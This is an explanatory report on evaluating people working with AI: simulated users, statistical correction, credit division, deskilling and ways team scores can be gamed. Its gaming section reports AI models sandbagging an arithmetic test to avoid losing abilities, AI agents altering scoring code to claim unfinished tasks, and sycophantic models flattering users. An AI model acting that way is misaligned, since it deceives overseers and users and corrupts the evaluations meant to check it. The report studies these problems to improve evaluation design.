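Simulators are also too alike. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The simulators were least accurate at standing in for speakers of Indian English and of African American Vernacular English. They overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the scores. The agent's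 success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and running the same simulator more times does not reduce that uncertainty.

A language model simulating a person doesn't get tired or bored. Some researchers consider this an advantage because they can give simulated people very long questionnaires. But a test of whether someone supervising an AI stays alert for three hours depends on that person getting tired. Kulveit and colleagues expect simulators to underrepresent fatigue, emotion and cognitive biases, so they don't accept simulators as a substitute for real participants.

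A simulator from the same family as the tested model raises a further problem. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with distorted photographs, the judgments of two neural networks were much more alike than those of a person and a network. If language models are similarly alike, replacing the person with a model removes much of what the person could have added. The simulator may also phrase its requests in the way the tested model handles best.

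### Why resemblance is not enough

Researchers often defend simulated participants by showing that they behaved like real ones in an earlier study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) calls this heuristic validation and argues that it cannot support firm conclusions about people. The paper gives two conditions, based on work by Ludwig and colleagues, for using simulated answers as if they came from people.

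One condition is that the model has not seen the test material in training. Otherwise, its success is weak evidence of how it will do on new material. Of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants in a cited review, only one tested the models on new scenarios.

The other condition is that the simulator's errors are unrelated to what the study compares. Suppose real lawyers score 70 with model A and 66 with model B, while simulated lawyers score 71 and 73. The simulator is off by only four points on average, but it ranks the models in the wrong order because its error is larger with B. That could happen if the simulator and B belong to the same model family. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%.

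An evaluator can't check this condition for A and B without testing people with both, which the simulator was supposed to avoid. A simulator's good record in other studies is only weak evidence that the condition holds. When Cui and colleagues simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. In an uplift trial, a simulator with that tendency would often make a useless AI appear to help.

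### Correcting simulated scores with a small human sample

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to measure the simulator's error and remove it. In the simplest version, the evaluator runs the simulator on many tasks and has people do a random sample of similar ones. She runs the simulator on the sampled tasks too, and calculates

corrected score = average of all simulated runs + average of (human score − simulated score) on the shared tasks.

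Suppose the simulator averages 78 over 5,000 tasks. On the 100 tasks that people also did, people average 64 and the simulator averages 76. The corrected score is 78 + (64 − 76) = 66. This is 2 points above the people's own average because the simulator averages 2 points less on the 100 shared tasks than on the 5,000, which suggests that the shared tasks were slightly harder for people too.

The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however bad the simulator is, but it can add noise. Let *n* be the number of human runs, σ² the variance of both the human and the simulated scores, and ρ the correlation between them on the same task. If there are so many simulated runs that chance barely affects their average, the corrected score has a variance of

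2(1 − ρ)σ² / n.

The human runs alone give a variance of σ²/n. The corrected score is more precise only if 2(1 − ρ) < 1, so ρ must be above 1/2. Below that, variation in the simulator's scores on the shared tasks adds more noise than it removes. With a finite number N of simulated runs, the threshold rises to 1/2 + n/(2N), or 0.55 for 100 human and 1,000 simulated runs.

A refinement called prediction-powered inference starts from the people's average and adjusts it by only a fraction of the correction calculated from the simulator. With the best fraction, the variance is (1 − ρ²)σ²/n, so even a weak correlation reduces it a little. The next table shows how many people each version needs to match the precision of 100 people without a simulator.

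| Correlation ρ | Simple correction | With the best fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.63 | 74 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The trained *ChatBench* simulator would probably reduce the number of people needed by less than the 26 to 40 in every 100 that its correlation of 0.63 implies. That correlation compares averages over several conversations per question, but the formulas require the correlation between single runs, which is lower because chance affects a single run more than an average.

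Actual savings have been modest. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for the best fraction, that gain of about 13% corresponds to a correlation of about a third. In the earlier trial to detect a five-point difference, a similar gain would cut each group from 1,375 people to about 1,220.

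The correction also applies only to the kinds of people, tasks and AI models in the human sample. An evaluator who measures the simulator's error with last year's model and uses that measurement to correct results for this year's model is again assuming that the error stays the same. To compare two models, she needs people working with both. Hullman and colleagues point out that the human sample has to be large enough to measure the error reliably, and ask whether researchers who have collected that many responses would be just as happy using only those.

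### Debugging, screening and ranking

Simulated collaborators are safest where a wrong answer does little harm and someone will discover it. A developer can run a thousand simulated sessions overnight to see whether the interface loses messages, whether the AI ever asks a question, or what it does when a user changes her mind. Any fault a session exposes is real, even though the user was simulated. Sessions without faults are weaker evidence, because real users may do things that no simulator did.

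Simulators can also help developers decide which versions to test with people. A developer with 20 versions might drop those that do badly with several simulators from different model families, and keep any that do badly with only one. Hullman and colleagues see a similar role for simulation in choosing between study designs, but warn that a simulator's ranking is coarser than it looks.

Simulators' errors are too large for a final ranking. Leading models often differ by a few points, while changing the simulator can move one agent's score by 9. A published ranking based on simulators would also encourage developers to tune their models to the simulators. Claims about uplift, or about whether a novice could carry out a dangerous procedure, depend even more on the human mistakes and limits that simulators reproduce badly.

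Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare models broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes both easy and hard ones. Evaluators should report whether the models rank the same with people as with simulators. They should also use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to check it, because a simulator will look more realistic than it is on the conversations it was tuned to.

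## Dividing credit between the person and the AI

A team score measures what a person and an AI achieved together, but employers, AI developers and courts often want to know how much each contributed. Contribution can mean how much worse the team would have done without each partner, who produced which part of the work, or who had the decisive idea.

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI for a memo on whether a client can leave a lease early, and the AI drafts 1,500 words about notice periods. She replies with one sentence, telling it to start from the fact that the landlord has left the boiler broken all winter. The AI rewrites the memo around the landlord's breach, and it now covers nine of the ten relevant points. In the same time, the lawyer alone would have covered six, and the AI without her sentence would have covered four.

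The memo would have scored five points lower without the lawyer and three points lower without the AI, even though the AI wrote every word. The lawyer had the decisive idea, although the client had told her about the boiler. If the AI had asked whether anything was wrong with the flat, it would have a claim to credit for the idea too.

### Shapley shares

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the best-known formula for dividing a joint result in 1953. Each partner's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining, as *SAVOIR* (2026) explains. If the lawyer joins first, she adds six points and the AI adds three. If the AI joins first, it adds four and she adds five. Her share of the memo's nine points is therefore 5.5, and the AI's is 3.5.

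For any two partners, with H for the human-alone score, A for the AI-alone score and T for the team score, the shares are

person = ½ [H + (T − A)] and AI = ½ [A + (T − H)].

The person's share is thus the average of her solo score and the AI benefit, and the AI's share is the average of its solo score and the uplift. In *CentaurEval*, the coding benchmark made up of tasks chosen because AI could hardly ever solve them alone, people solved 18.89% of tasks alone, the AI solved 0.67%, and teams solved 31.11%. The person's share is ½ (18.89 + 30.44), or about 24.7 points, and the AI's is ½ (0.67 + 12.22), or about 6.4.

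The next table varies the AI-alone score and keeps the human-alone and team scores the same. The 2.89% score is the benchmark's result after a researcher fixed technical faults for the AI, and the last two scores are invented.

| AI-alone score | Team score | Person's share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67% | 31.11% | 24.7 | 6.4 |
| 2.89% | 31.11% | 23.6 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 31.11% | 15.0 | 16.1 |
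| 50% | 31.11% | 0.0 | 31.1 |

Each point the AI adds to its score when working alone moves half a point of credit from the person to the AI, even if the teams perform as before. The split also depends on the scoring rule. In *CentaurEval*, the AI's share of the credit rises from 21% to 36% when results are scored by the average percentage of tests passed.

The case for the formula is that no other rule meets four conditions, which *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) restates. The shares must add up to the whole result. A partner who never changes the result must get nothing, and two partners who always add the same amount must get the same share. Each partner's shares for two pieces of work must add up to that partner's share for both together. Doron-Arad and Mossel also assume that an extra partner never lowers the result. The last row of the table violates this assumption,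 as do the many real teams that perform worse than the AI alone.

The two solo scores in *CentaurEval* add up to 19.56 points, so the other 11.55 points of the team's score appear only when the person and the AI work together. The formula gives each of them half of these points, whatever happened in the sessions. In a questionnaire, 51% of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another algorithm. Twelve of the 15 best performers said so, compared with about 11 of the other 30. If credit went to whoever had the decisive idea, the AI might deserve much more than 21%. But these answers are self-reported, and good programmers may be better at recognizing a good suggestion.

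### Fair shares and bad incentives

A worker who knows how her employer divides the credit may choose methods that increase her share. Suppose a programmer can use an AI's finished solution, worth $100 to her firm, or write her own, worth $10. If the AI's solution needs nothing from her, her Shapley share is zero for using it and $10 for writing her own, so she gets more credit by choosing the solution that is worth less to the firm.

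Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the problem affects Shapley's formula and every other rule that hands out the whole value, gives nothing to people who could not have contributed, and meets a condition about diminishing returns that is weaker than the one about adding up two pieces of work. Under such a rule, credit cannot depend on how else someone could have obtained the same result, so an AI keeps its full share even if a free rival would have written the same code.

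An employer could instead split the value equally among everyone who could have contributed in any way. The programmer would then get $50 for using the AI's solution and $5 for using her own, so she would choose the better one. But this rule gives someone who could have made only a tiny contribution as much as the main author.

### Measuring ability with AI separately

Statistical models can estimate what people and AI contribute across many tasks, without settling who deserves credit for any one of them. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They gave each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. In a simplified model of this kind, the chances of a right answer are

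alone: 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)), and with AI: 1 / (1 + e^−(κ + m − d)),

where θ is the person's solo ability, κ her ability with AI, m the contribution of the particular AI model, and d the difficulty of the question.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and κ + m is 1.8. On a hard question, with d at 1, the person's chance of answering correctly rises from 38% alone to 69% with AI. On an easy one, with d at −1, it rises from 82% to 94%. The advantage is 1.3 on the model's scale both times, but it raises the person's chance by 31 percentage points on the hard question and about 12 on the easy one. An evaluator who compares raw scores could credit the AI with special strength on hard questions when the person had more room to improve on them.

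The study covered 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23, so the smaller model produced most of the gain seen with the larger one. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but this report calls it uplift because they compare people working with AI to people working alone.

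Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that a model with two separate abilities predicted people's answers in the analysis better than a model with one, by about five standard errors. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not merely copying its answers. They replaced a wrong answer of their own with a right one on 17% to 19% of the easiest questions and 31% to 38% of the hardest, though some of this improvement may come from having a second try.

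Theory of mind, the skill of judging what others know, predicted how well people performed with AI but not how well they performed alone. The estimated benefit of AI was about zero for a person with a theory-of-mind score of zero, although the interval around that estimate is wide. Moment-to-moment changes in how well a person took the AI's perspective also affected the quality of its replies. Nobody assigned people different levels of this ability, so something associated with it, such as careful writing, could be the real cause.

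A person may also work unusually well with one AI and badly with another. Riedl and Rosas note that data with a single AI partner cannot separate this fit from general ability with AI. To separate them, each person would have to work with several models, and the study would need many people and questions. *ChatBench*, for example, includes 7,336 conversations about 396 questions. Evaluators should be more careful when they use the same statistics to estimate the ability of AI models themselves. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which researchers developed the standard methods.

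### Credit from transcripts

An evaluator who has only one memo and its history can look at the edits, since software can record which words the person typed, which came from the AI, and which survived into the final version. This shows who wrote which part. But Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a person may write every sentence while the AI sets the angle and the criteria, or may make the plan and let the AI write nearly everything.

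A more ambitious method breaks the goal of a piece of work into detailed requirements and traces each one to its source in the conversation. Ye describes a 2026 study of this kind by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on small decisions. Users did not always notice those decisions, so asking them afterwards who decided what would miss some of the AI's influence.

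Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use information theory instead. They measure how surprising a text is to the AI model that produced it, first without the person's input and then with it. If p(y) is the probability of the text y without the input x, and p(y|x) its probability with the input, the human contribution is

φ = [log p(y|x) − log p(y)] / [−log p(y)].

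Suppose a poem contains 1,000 bits of surprise. If the person supplied a detailed summary that reduces this to 400, φ is 60%. If she supplied only a title that reduces it to 900, φ is 10%.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had AI models polish a complete human text or write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, just a subject. The measured human contribution fell in that order, as it should. They also showed people 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which contained more human contribution. The measure agreed with people about 96% of the time, but the test excluded close cases, where the two scores differed by 0.1 or less.

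The measure is a poor guide to who had the decisive idea because it is based on how surprising a contribution is, regardless of its value. Suppose the AI was equally likely to build the lease memo around the notice period or the boiler, and the lawyer's sentence determined which one it chose. Her sentence doubles the probability of the final text, so it contributes one bit. If the memo contains 5,000 bits, her share is 0.02%, even though the choice raised the memo's score from four points to nine. Her share would have been far higher if she had pasted in a long list of serial numbers for the AI to copy.

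### Labels for augmentation and automation

Some classifiers label whole conversations or tasks as either augmentation, where the AI helps a person do the work, or automation, where the AI does the work for them. Anthropic's Economic Index reports the share of each. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the share of tasks that the Index automatically classified as augmentation rose from 47% in 2025 to 52% in 2026.

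The labels describe how people use the AI, so they don't show how much either partner added to the result. A lawyer may discuss a memo with an AI for an hour and end up with the memo the AI would have written anyway. Another may hand over the whole task with one instruction that nobody else would have thought of. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that users choose tasks that suit the AI, correct its output and solve parts of the problem themselves. The log records little or none of the work done before or outside the conversation.

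The trend is also hard to interpret. Suppose 40% of coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks count as augmentation. If writing grows from 35% to 60% of all use, and coding makes up the rest, the overall share rises from 47% to 52% without anyone changing how they work. An update to the classifier could have the same effect. Anthropic sells the product whose use it classifies, and outsiders cannot easily check the labels against private conversations. Independent researchers could ask a sample of users to share their conversations and finished work, and compare the labels with what those users would have done without AI.

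### When each partner changes the other

Edit histories and solo scores can both mislead because people behave differently when they have an AI. Suppose a lawyer finds seven legal points without AI. With an AI draft, she stops looking after finding two and takes six more from the draft, so the memo has eight. The edit history credits the AI with six points, but the AI raised her score by only one, because she would have found the other five herself. If the draft instead prompts her to remember a point she would have forgotten, the edit history credits her alone.

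Riedl and Rosas separate four kinds of information about a result: what only the person has, what only the AI has, what both have, and what becomes available only when they combine what they know. Suppose the lawyer holds one copy of a signature, the AI holds another, and the question is whether they match. Neither can tell from one copy, so the whole answer comes from combining the two copies. Shapley's formula would divide the credit equally, but that split follows from its symmetry condition and does not measure who contributed more. Riedl and Rosas also count as information from the combination any knowledge that a person had all along but expresses only after the AI prompts her, though she might reasonably say that the idea was hers.

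An evaluator could avoid some of this by randomly withholding one thing at a time, such as the AI's first draft or its questions, and seeing how the final memo changes. That shows what the draft or the questions caused, including their effect on the lawyer. Testing every message in a long session is impractical, though, because ten messages can be kept or withheld in 1,024 combinations, and a person who has already worked on the problem cannot start afresh for each one.

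### Models, workers and mistakes

A buyer can compare two models using team scores from a randomized trial, without dividing the credit. Shapley shares would make the comparison worse, because a model's share rises with its solo score even if people do no better with it. In the earlier example, model P produced more uplift than model Q when people had two hours. But Q's share would be larger, at 47 points against P's 30, because Q scored 70 alone and P scored 30.

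By the same arithmetic, a worker's share of the credit can fall when her employer buys a better AI, even if her own work is as good as before. The employer would learn more from separate tests with and without AI, but a worker who does well with one model may not do as well with the next. *CentaurEval* urges extreme caution about using such results in hiring or performance reviews, because the scores could be biased and miss much of what makes a good engineer.

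Workers may also hide their use of AI if they expect to lose credit for it. Ye cites a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists widely used AI to draft, summarize and translate, but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might see them as lazy or careless. If an employer uses transcripts to judge effort, workers have a reason to switch to private tools, and the transcripts the employer sees will understate what AI contributed.

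Responsibility for a mistake does not follow from shares of the work either. Suppose an AI invents a court case in a legal memo and the lawyer fails to notice. A Shapley calculation would split the damage equally because the error needed both failures, but the lawyer signed the memo and the AI cannot answer to the client. Ye wants institutions to specify which judgments a person must be able to explain, defend and correct. In peer review, for example, a reviewer could use a criticism suggested by an AI if she had checked it and could defend it herself.

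But a signature can also make someone responsible for a decision she had little power to change. Ye uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A team evaluation can help identify when this happens. If the firm allows ten minutes to check a memo, an evaluator can give 100 lawyers the same time with a memo that contains an invented case. If 90 find it, the lawyer who missed it was probably careless. If only ten do, the firm is relying on a check that most lawyers cannot complete in the time allowed.

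## How team scores can be gamed

A firm that promises to buy whichever AI produces the largest uplift gives developers a reason to raise that number, which they can do without giving the firm's lawyers better help. Uplift and synergy are each one score minus another, so someone can raise either by lowering the subtracted score, even if the team's work stays the same.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

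Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from its goal.

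Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose twenty models all have a true team score of 60, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The model at the top of the leaderboard will score about 65.6 on average, by luck. This is fairly harmless if the errors follow a normal distribution, because a higher score still indicates a better model on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can instead indicate worse performance. A benchmark that scores teams by the earnings of a simulated business could have this problem if a bug occasionally pays out millions.

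Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. People may accept suggestions faster from a good assistant than from a mediocre one. But if a developer gets the average acceptance time down to one second, people have probably stopped reading the suggestions.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it a sign of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, an AI that asks a lawyer many questions may help her because it notices which facts are missing. Training another AI to ask more questions would not necessarily make it notice missing facts.

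Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with a different goal, such as a developer who enters its most practised user in a competition between models. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. A developer whose sales depend on uplift could likewise profit from customers who can no longer work without its product.

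The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional kind does not resemble what Goodhart had in mind. The categories also overlap, since an adversary can exploit any of the other three. It is more practical for an evaluator to ask how someone could change each score than to sort problems into these categories.

### Uplift and the human-alone score

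In the earlier example, a person scores 40 alone and 65 with model P, an uplift of 25. If her solo score falls to 30 and the team score stays at 65, uplift rises to 35, although the memos she writes with P are no better. An evaluator could cause such a drop quickly by paying the control group badly or taking away its search engine. It could also happen over months if people who rely on AI lose their skills.

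A lower baseline doesn't change how two models rank in a single trial, but it misleads anyone who compares uplifts from separate trials or takes a large uplift as proof of a good product.

Several studies have measured how people perform without AI after using it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics. Some used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, some used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had no AI. According to PsyPost, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. The next table sets the control group's results at 100.

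| Group | Practice with the assigned tool | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

An evaluator who scored only the practice sessions would have ranked both chatbots far above working without AI. KQED reports that on the later test, students who had used GPT Base did worse than the control group, and those who had used GPT Tutor did no better than the control group. Asking the students would not have revealed this, because those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

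The trial shows that students learned less with GPT Base, not that they lost a skill they already had. The trial covered one subject at one school for a few sessions, so the effect of a year's use could be larger or smaller.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned 52 people to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the other group. The AI group finished the programming task about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write all the code. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more curious to begin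 with. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not test what participants remembered later.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out such growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

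Nobody assigned the software at random, and the review notes that changes in the patients, the season or longer trends could explain the drop. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which they took as a sign that even skilled doctors are affected. But a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

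A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
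|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group showed a detectable change from before to afterwards. But the result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points, almost as large as the drop in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no group that never used the software, so gains from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss.

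*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found that doctors who had trained with such software later performed better, though it compared only six people, retrospectively. The evidence that AI can keep beginners from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes experts worse. None of these studies found a developer deliberately making users dependent to raise an uplift score, so that remains a prediction.

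### Synergy and the AI-alone score

Model Q scored 70 alone and 72 with the same person, so its synergy was 2. Suppose an evaluator runs Q alone with a careless prompt, too few tokens and no search tool, and it scores 50. Synergy then appears to be 22. The apparent synergy cannot rise above 32 this way, because the evaluator subtracts the person's score of 40 once Q's solo score falls below it.

A poor setup can be accidental, as the technical faults in *CentaurEval* showed. Researchers who hope to show that people still matter have little reason to keep looking for such faults. Most developers have the opposite incentive, because they advertise how well their models work alone. A developer that published a low solo score in a team benchmark and a high one in its own announcement would have to explain the difference.

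A model could also do worse on purpose, which safety researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research set up a situation to see whether this could happen. It gave models a document stating that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead to the removal of some of their abilities, and three of the models then got fewer questions right. To inflate synergy, a model would have to hold back when tested alone and work normally with a person. There is no known case of a model doing this on a team benchmark.

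### Approving the AI's work and choosing the best people

Sometimes the easiest way to raise a team score is to tell the person to approve everything. In the *ChatBench* data, a contestant working with GPT-4o could have gained 3.3 points on average by submitting the AI's answers unread. This would be sensible if only accuracy mattered, but the team score would then not measure how well the AI works with people. For the same reason, an AI that can do everything alone may win a team benchmark, which is the objection discussed earlier.

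Offering people money to think for themselves does not necessarily stop them from copying the AI. In an experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), some participants chose to solve problems independently and then submitted answers that matched the AI's recommendations. The paper treats this as a way of collecting bonuses without doing the work. A matching answer can also be honest, because a person and an AI will often agree when both are right. The evaluator therefore has to compare the rate of matches with the rate that independent work would produce.

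The AI may cheat too. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes evaluations of AI agents in which models changed the scoring code to get credit for tasks they had not completed. A human partner might notice and object, or might see only that the tests had passed.

Competitions have a larger problem when they let each company choose the person who works with its model. Suppose people's scores with a model average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. If a company could identify the best of 50 users, that person would score about 94 on average. The models may differ by only a few points, so the ranking would mostly show which company had searched hardest for talent.

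### Flattery and votes

Satisfaction ratings can rise when an AI tells people what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views, and that they sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A developer that trains a model on such ratings therefore rewards some flattery as well as helpfulness.

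In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too eager to please. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small A/B test before the release had seemed to like the new version, so the update went ahead. A team evaluation that relied on user satisfaction would have the same problem, because an AI that praises a lawyer's flawed memo may get a better rating than one that points out the error.

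LMArena shows what can happen when ratings like these decide a public ranking. Visitors to the site type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Their votes are similar to the satisfaction ratings in a centaur evaluation, though LMArena isn't one, because nobody has to complete a task with the answer.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticized the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion* for letting some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Large companies tested up to 27 versions this way, according to tianpan.co. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would be about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

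LMArena replied that every developer was free to submit versions for testing, so a company that submitted fewer was not treated unfairly. It also argued that publishing scores for models the public cannot use makes no sense. The first argument is weaker for a small laboratory, which may not be able to afford 27 versions. Fresh votes after a model's release can remove the part of its lead that came from luck. But if the company chose a version because voters liked its cheerful tone, new voters will probably like it too.

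### Training on a team score

No developer appears to have announced training a frontier model to raise its score on a team benchmark. This is only weak evidence that none has, because developers do not publish everything they train on. Few team benchmarks exist, and testing people during training would be slow and expensive.

For *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on rewards calculated from conversations with simulated users. In a test with 201 real people, users were more satisfied and finished sooner with the trained model than with the original. A large developer could use the same approach, but its model would learn to exploit any differences between the simulated users and real people.

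Sycophancy and selective submission have already affected products or rankings that depend on human approval. The concern that developers would also make people dependent on a model, or train it to underperform without a human partner, is a prediction based on developers' incentives.

### What each defence leaves open

Unaided tests before and after the team session can reveal a falling baseline. In the example with model P, they would show that the person's own score had dropped from 40 to 30. Uplift measured against her first test is still 25. But a test on the same afternoon will miss a loss of skill that happens over a year. Even a study of 5,000 colonoscopies could not rule out a loss of five points. If learning earns points, an entrant can also deliberately do badly on the first test.

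*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes measures that distinguish AI that strengthens people's thinking from AI that replaces it. The paper tries these measures only on simulated people, who learn and forget according to simplified rules, and leaves long-term studies of real people to future work.

To fix the poor setup, someone with no stake in the result should run the AI-alone condition, using the same tools and token budget as the teams and adjusting the prompt on practice tasks first. For model Q, this would restore the score of 70 and bring synergy back to 2. It costs little because it needs no participants. However, a model that holds back may do so for every evaluator. Evaluators can partly check for this by reading transcripts, since an AI that solves a problem in a team session without useful input from the person should usually be able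 to solve it alone.

When the evaluator chooses the participants and assigns them to models at random, a company can't win by finding the best user. But it can still tune its model to the kind of people the evaluator usually recruits, such as students on a crowd-work platform. Participants may also still not read the AI's work, and they are as susceptible to flattery as anyone else.

Fresh tasks prevent a model from scoring well on questions it saw in training. *Benchmarking Is Broken* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system that would run tests in a sealed environment, replace its tasks continually and publish details only after a delay. New tasks also keep luck in the selection from inflating the reported score if developers choose their best version on one set and the evaluator reports its score on another. But a new set may be harder or easier than the last, which makes scores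 from different years difficult to compare. Fresh tasks also don't stop people from losing skills or approving whatever the AI produces.

Reporting several measures together makes it harder to improve one at the expense of another. A reader who sees the human-alone, AI-alone and team scores can tell whether uplift rose because the team improved or because the person got worse. If satisfaction rises while the number of errors people catch falls, flattery is a likely explanation. But more measures also give developers more results to choose from. Suppose two models are equally good on 13 independent measures, and the evaluator tests for a difference on each measure at the usual 5% level. A given model will appear significantly better on at least one measure about 28% of the time, and its developer can advertise that result. Naming the main measure before the trial prevents this, although developers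 then know which score to work on.

None of these five defences reliably detects a person who approves everything unread, because careless approval looks the same as justified trust whenever the AI is right. Evaluators can tell the two apart by planting mistakes in the AI's output. These mistakes have to resemble the AI's own, because otherwise entrants who learn what they look like can train people to find only the planted ones.
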